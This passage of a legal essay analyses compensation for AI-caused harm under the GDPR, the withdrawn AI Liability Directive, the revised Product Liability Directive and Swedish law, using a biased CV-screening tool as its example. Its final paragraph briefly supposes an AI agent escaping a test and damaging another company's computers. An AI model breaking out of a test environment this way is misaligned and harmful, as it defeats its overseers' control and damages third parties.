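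Much of her other work is about data protection and privacy. She wrote *The Relationship Between Damages and Administrative Fines*, on the GDPR, with Jane Reichel. She also co-edited *Skadeståndslagen 50 år* (2022), a book on the Tort Liability Act, according to a footnote by the legal scholar Sandra Friberg. The list of her journal articles and book chapters on lawpub.se covers 2019 to January 2024. It includes work on GDPR fines and data sharing, but no title about liability for AI.

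In the 2022 article, Chamberlain predicts that immaterial harm could become the most common harm caused by AI systems, as it is for breaches of data protection rules. She gives no figures. Her prediction is plausible for systems that assess people, such as those used in education, recruitment and policing, but less so for AI in vehicles and machinery. She concludes that the EU may need a rule on compensation for immaterial harm from AI, similar to Article 82 of the GDPR.

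### Parliament's threshold and Article 82 GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because of a breach of the regulation. Parliament's draft was much less generous, covering immaterial harm only if it was significant and led to a verifiable economic loss. The victim had to show considerable detriment and an objective impairment of their personal interests. Courts were to calculate the loss from, for example, the victim's average past income, which would be difficult for a student with no income. Distress alone, however severe, would not have been compensated. The draft therefore excluded much of the harm that Chamberlain expects to be most common.

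The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since widened the gap with its 2023 judgment in *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (C-300/21). The court held that, to receive compensation, a victim must show that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage, but that member states may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness.

Sandberg (2026), in *Skadeståndsansvaret enligt GDPR*, an overview of the court's case law, explains that even minor immaterial harm now qualifies. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse leaked data can be enough, even if nobody has done so yet. The amounts are often small. Swedish awards normally start at SEK 3,000, a few hundred euros, according to the law firm Lindahl's *Damages claims for breaches of GDPR are becoming more common*. Arpalı (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*,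 points out that the difficulty now is separating real damage from ordinary inconvenience.

Chamberlain describes Article 82 GDPR as a form of strict liability that a company can escape by proving it was not responsible. Lawyers disagreed about this when she wrote. The CJEU decided against strict liability in December 2023 (case C-667/21). According to Houthoff's *Article 82 GDPR* (2024), liability requires fault, but courts presume it unless the company proves otherwise. *One two three fault CJEU rules on civil liability requirements* notes some tension with two other recent judgments, in which the court listed only a breach, damage and a causal link as conditions. Sandberg nevertheless regards the question as settled.

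A company can rebut the presumption by showing that it took appropriate technical and organisational measures, or that their absence made no difference to the damage. As Sandberg explains, the CJEU ruled in *GP v juris GmbH* (2024) that a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that an employee ignored instructions. In that case, a lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database company after he had objected to it.

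| | Resolution: listed systems | Resolution: other AI systems | Article 82 GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict | Presumed fault | Presumed fault |
| What the victim must prove | Harm caused by the system | Harm caused by the system | A breach of the GDPR, and harm caused by it |
| Compensation for distress without economic loss | No | No | Yes |
| Upper limit | €2 million or €1 million | Set by national law | None in Article 82 |

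The CJEU's decision brings Article 82 closer to Parliament's rule for unlisted systems, the rule Chamberlain compared it with. But Article 82 can no longer serve as a precedent for strict liability for immaterial harm. If legislators copied it for AI, victims could recover for distress without any economic loss, but a careful operator could still avoid liability.

### Harm that the law does not recognise

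Changing the basis of liability does not help a victim whose harm the law does not count as damage. Li's *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* defines a risk as a possible cost to others, harm as a disadvantage that someone has already suffered, and damage as harm that the law recognises as a ground for compensation. The AI Act regulates risks to fundamental rights across the EU, but which harms count as damage varies by country because national law largely decides this. For instance, many countries do not compensate purely economic loss.

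According to Li, a rejected job applicant cannot recover for the lost opportunity itself under German equal treatment law, and can claim only up to three months' wages. Some harms are not covered by any law. If a social media platform uses AI to manipulate its users, they lose some of their autonomy, but a court is unlikely to treat that loss as damage, and the users may never notice it.

This is a serious problem for attaching strict liability to the high-risk category. Strict liability would help a pedestrian whose leg is broken by an autonomous vehicle, because every legal system recognises that injury as damage, but it might do nothing for an applicant rejected by a biased tool. Chamberlain sees part of the problem, so she wants the EU to examine compensation for immaterial harm. Li thinks it would be unwise to harmonise the concept of damage across the EU at this stage, and suggests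 other compensation schemes if adapting tort law proves too difficult.

### Strict liability without risk categories

Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, reject risk categories as a basis for liability but support strict liability. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which they were writing about, borrowed the concept of risk from the AI Act. They call this "misplaced" because tort law applies after the risk has turned into harm. A broken arm is the same injury whether or not the system that caused it was high-risk.

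This is a good reason not to let the AI Act's label decide what a victim receives, but risk still matters in tort law. Courts in negligence cases consider how likely the damage was before it happened, and legislators impose strict liability on dynamite blasting because of what could go wrong.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra also rely on risk, arguing that the risks inherent in AI systems could justify harmonising EU law in the direction of strict liability. AI systems are becoming more autonomous and harder to predict, so an assessment made before sale will miss some dangers, and victims need an easy way to get compensation afterwards. The argument is strongest for systems that act with little supervision. Applied to all AI, it would cover spam filters as well as driverless shuttles, and Chamberlain's objection to treating every high-risk system as a dangerous activity would be even stronger.

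## Does compliance with the AI Act decide who pays for harm?

The AI Act sets duties and fines but leaves compensation to other laws, in which a breach of the Act can serve as evidence. A company that follows every rule in the Act can therefore still have to pay damages, while a company that breaks several can owe a particular victim nothing.

The Commission's two liability proposals of September 2022 would have given such evidence more weight. Chamberlain writes that their central theme was easing the victim's burden of proof where the causal link is hard to establish, and that they were "not primarily focused on AI risk categories". Parliament had said in its 2020 resolution that some AI systems are so opaque that it could be "extremely expensive or even impossible" to find out who controlled the risk, or which code or data caused the harm.

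Chamberlain is right about the purpose of the liability proposals, but the AI Liability Directive relied on the high-risk category more than her short summary suggests. Its rules on disclosing evidence applied only to high-risk systems, and its rules on causation differed between high-risk systems and others. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2022) calls the liability proposals and the AI Act "inherently intertwined", because the Act gave affected people no individual rights and the liability proposals contained no detailed rules on how to develop or use AI. He objects to using the same high-risk category in both, because the Act's category partly concerns dangers to society, whereas a damages claim concerns the danger to one person.

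### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The proposed AI Liability Directive left the grounds for liability to national law and changed only how victims could prove a fault-based claim. Suppose the CV-screening tool marks down people with career breaks, and the large firm's system automatically rejects a well-qualified applicant who spent two years caring for a parent.

To get evidence, the applicant would first have asked the provider or the employer for relevant records, such as documentation of the training data or logs of the tool's decisions. If the company refused, the applicant could have asked a court to order disclosure, presenting enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could then have ordered the company to disclose what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.

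If the company ignored the order to disclose evidence during a claim for damages, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. A provider that withheld its records on training data, for example, would have had to show that the data met the Act's quality requirements. This would have given companies a reason to keep good records and hand them over.

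The court could then have presumed a causal link between the breach and the tool's output, here the low score. The applicant had to meet three conditions:

1. The defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The applicant could prove this, or the court could presume it after a refusal to disclose.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
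3. The output had caused the damage.

In a claim against the provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of the AI Act's requirements on data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the correction of known problems could meet the first condition. A professional user (a "deployer" in the final Act) could trigger the presumption by ignoring the instructions or feeding the system irrelevant data. Failing to file a document with an authority would not normally have been enough, because such a duty does not directly protect anyone from injury.

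The defendant could rebut the presumption, or avoid it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation.

The third condition would have been a serious obstacle for the applicant. The directive made it easier to link the provider's mistake to the low score, but the applicant would still have had to prove that the low score lost them the job. If 2,000 suitable people compete for 100 jobs, each has on average a 5% chance of getting one. An applicant could therefore prove that the tool had treated them wrongly but not that it had cost them a salary.

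The small firm's applicants would have had even less help. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision, because the victim can trace the damage to a human act in the ordinary way. The directive would therefore have treated the two firms differently, although the AI Act classifies their tool as high-risk in both. This would have taken some account of individual circumstances, which is Chamberlain's concern, though an owner who reads every CV may still be influenced by the score without noticing.

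### Why compliance would not have been a complete defence

Under the proposal, complying with the AI Act would not in itself have freed a company from liability. A provider that had met all the listed requirements would have avoided the presumption of causation, but the victim could still have tried to prove negligence and causation under national law. Member states could also have kept rules more favourable to victims.

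There are good reasons not to let compliance with the Act rule out liability. The Act requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, so some people will suffer harm from systems that comply. A provider may also learn of a danger that the technical standards do not cover. Swedish courts usually look to written rules when they assess negligence, but a defendant who followed the rules may still have been careless in the circumstances. For instance, an employer might use a compliant hiring tool as instructed but keep using it after staff notice that it rejects good candidates.

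Compliance is also weak evidence if nobody independent has checked it, as with the CV-screening tool. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticises the Act's reliance on self-certification and its weak oversight. If a court treated a self-awarded CE mark as a full defence, it would in effect let the defendant decide whether it was liable.

### The withdrawal

In February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, and it formally did so later that year. It explained that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal, and said it would consider whether to present another one or choose a different approach. At the time of the announcement, the Commission was promising to simplify EU law for businesses, and technology companies had lobbied against the directive.

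Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty and an imbalance of power that would benefit large technology companies. Critics also argued that having no common rules would not simplify matters, since companies would face different liability laws in each of the 27 member states. In healthcare, Health Law Blog Sweden (2025) questioned how well the AI Act deals with liability when systems malfunction, despite its strong preventive measures.

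The Commission's reason was political, and it did not answer the criticism of the proposal itself. Hacker had called the two proposals "half-hearted" because they relied on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He wanted a single regulation that would apply the same way everywhere. The AI Liability Directive left fault and damage to national law, so it would have only partly reduced the differences between countries.

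### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU did adopt the other proposal, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It replaces the 1985 rules on manufacturers' strict liability. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone developed or supplied it as part of a business.

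The directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. If that company is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or, in some cases, another business in the supply chain. An employer that only uses the tool is not liable under the directive, but it can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the tool and puts the new version into use. Parliament's 2020 resolution had focused on operators instead.

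The revised Product Liability Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that the victim did not use exclusively for work. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes. Under its preamble, purely economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Wachter criticises the 2022 proposals for both this directive and the AI Liability Directive, saying they concentrate on material harm and neglect immaterial, financial and social harm. This criticism is fair to the Product Liability Directive but less fair to the AI Liability Directive, which, according to EUbusiness, would have covered any type of damage recognised in national law, including damage from discrimination or a breach of privacy.

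A product is defective if it is not as safe as people can reasonably expect. *En ny produktansvarslag* (Regeringen, August 2026), the Swedish government's draft implementing law, lists the factors that courts must consider, including compliance with safety law, foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If the manufacturer retains control of the product, for example because it can supply software updates, the court looks at the product's safety when that control ended or when the damage occurred, whichever came first. The manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability for a dangerous update by showing that the original version was safe.

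The victim must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under the Swedish draft, the court presumes a defect in four situations:

- The defendant ignores a court order to produce evidence.
- The product breaches a legal safety requirement intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use or otherwise under normal circumstances.
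- The victim shows that a defect is probable, and full proof is impossible or particularly difficult.

The court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect, or if the victim would have particular difficulty fully proving the link but shows that it is probable. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

The presumption about legal safety requirements is the main connection with the AI Act. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the directive turns compliance with the Act into "a question of liability". Suppose an AI system in a medical device misses a tumour because its developer trained it on poor data. If the developer breached the Act's data requirements, the court could presume that the device is defective, and the developer would then have to prove otherwise. If the developer had only forgotten to register the system,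 the patient would struggle to argue that the registration rule was meant to prevent a missed diagnosis.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and victims cannot rely on a breach of those duties until they apply. Meanwhile, a patient can still point to breaches of existing safety law, including the rules on medical devices.

Here too, compliance is only one factor in deciding whether a product is defective, and a system that meets every requirement can still be less safe than people may reasonably expect. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the law required the feature that made the product defective, but this will be rare under the AI Act, which mostly sets goals and leaves the design to the provider.

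Manufacturers can also argue that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. The Swedish draft keeps this defence. It could matter a lot for AI, because developers often cannot predict how a system will behave. Partly for such reasons, Hacker calls the contrast between a fault-based directive and a strict one "fictional". They still differ, because under the strict one a manufacturer that took all reasonable care can be liable for a defect that somebody with the best available knowledge could have found.

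### Sweden's new Product Liability Act

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law. The Swedish government submitted its bill to parliament on 15 October. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that the Committee on Civil Affairs backed the bill on 19 November and that the vote was planned for 25 November. Under the August draft, the law would have started to apply on 9 December, but the bill moved the date to 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the EU deadline.

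The delay is short but could matter to someone injured by software that a company puts on the market in those weeks. Under the August draft, the old Act continues to apply to products that reached the market before the new one starts. CMS's *Product Liability and Warranty Litigation in Sweden* explains that the old Act, from 1992, does not generally treat software as a product, although it may cover a program that is integral to a computer and necessary for it to function. An EU directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until a state has implemented it. The victim might therefore have to ask a Swedish court to interpret the old Act as covering the software, or claim compensation from the Swedish state for implementing the directive late.

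The same transitional rule will affect older systems for much longer. A program sold in 2025 stays under the 1992 Act even if it injures someone in 2028, unless a substantial modification has made it a new product. Courts may have to decide how much updates must change an AI system before it counts as a new product.

### What the rejected applicant could claim

The revised Product Liability Directive offers almost no remedy to the applicant with the career break, because losing a chance of a job is neither an injury nor damage to property or data. Ordinary disappointment would not count as an injury either. If diagnosed with depression after the rejection, the applicant could in theory claim for personal injury, but would have to show that the tool was unsafe and that the rejection caused the illness.

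Swedish tort law is not much more helpful. Chamberlain's main rule is that victims can recover economic loss without a special provision, but there is a large exception for purely economic loss, which is financial loss unconnected to an injury or damaged property. Under the Tort Liability Act, a person who causes such a loss normally has to pay only if they committed a crime, though Swedish courts have allowed some other claims. Lost wages after a rejected application are purely economic loss. The rule on distress is similarly strict.

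The applicant should therefore look to other laws. Legal 500, a guide to law firms and national laws, lists the Discrimination Act and the GDPR among the Swedish rules that may apply to AI. The Discrimination Act covers seven grounds, including sex, age, ethnicity and disability. A tool that marks down career breaks may put women at a particular disadvantage, which can be indirect discrimination if the employer cannot justify it, even though career breaks are not one of the seven grounds. The applicant does not have to prove negligence. If they show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The Act gives a successful applicant compensation for the violation itself, but not for financial loss from a hiring decision.

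Under the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. The large firm would need to rely on one of these exceptions and, in most cases, let the applicant ask for a human review. If it broke these rules and caused damage by doing so, the applicant could claim compensation under Article 82, including for distress. The applicant can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision, which provides some of the evidence that the AI Liability Directive would have made available.

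| Legal basis | Who might pay | Lost wages | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Provider or employer | Only if national law covers them | Only if national law covers it |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Provider | Not for the rejection itself | Only as part of a recognised injury |
| Swedish Tort Liability Act | Provider or employer | Normally only after a crime | Normally only after certain crimes |
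| Swedish Discrimination Act | Employer | No, in hiring decisions | Yes, if there was discrimination |
| GDPR | Usually the employer | Yes, if a GDPR breach caused the loss | Yes, if a GDPR breach caused it |

The withdrawn directive would therefore have made less difference to this applicant than the political argument suggests. It would have helped them find out how the tool worked, but Swedish law would still have decided whether their loss could be compensated. Its presumptions also probably would not have applied to a claim under the Discrimination Act, because they concerned fault-based liability and that Act does not require fault. The directive would have been more useful to someone with a legally recognised injury but no way to examine the system that caused it.

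### National law and the calls for a new proposal

National law still decides most of what victims can claim when the revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover them. It defines fault, sets the standard of proof for causation and determines which losses count as damage. Courts can use the AI Act's duties to assess how a careful provider or deployer would have behaved, but courts in different member states may draw different conclusions from the same breach. German law, as Li notes, ties a rejected applicant's compensation to wages, whereas Swedish discrimination law does not. In *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, Li and Schütte (2024) considered the extent of harmonisation the first and most important question about the proposal, because the EU has no general law on liability for damages.

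In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. He argues that this would prevent the member states' rules from diverging. The victim would know whom to sue and would not have to show which duty in the AI Act the operator had breached, so compliance would no longer affect whether the operator was liable.

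This would be simpler than the withdrawn directive, and simpler than the 2020 resolution, under which a victim might have had several operators to choose from. But it would give the high-risk label even more influence over who pays. Chamberlain's objection to treating every high-risk system as a dangerous activity applies to it directly, as does Hacker's objection to using the AI Act's high-risk category for liability.

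The question returned to Parliament in autumn 2026. In an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the political groups supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about bringing liability rules back. A Green member of Parliament said that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we never call it innovative". The comparison works for AI that injures people, but the revised Product Liability Directive already covers such injuries. The case for another law is stronger for discrimination and financial loss, which the directive leaves out.

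It is also stronger for accidents during testing. Jahangir reports that recent incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have raised the question of who is responsible for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. Under the revised directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an agent escapes from a test and damages another company's computers, that company cannot claim under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can. It would have to rely on national law and, in most countries, prove that the developer had been careless.
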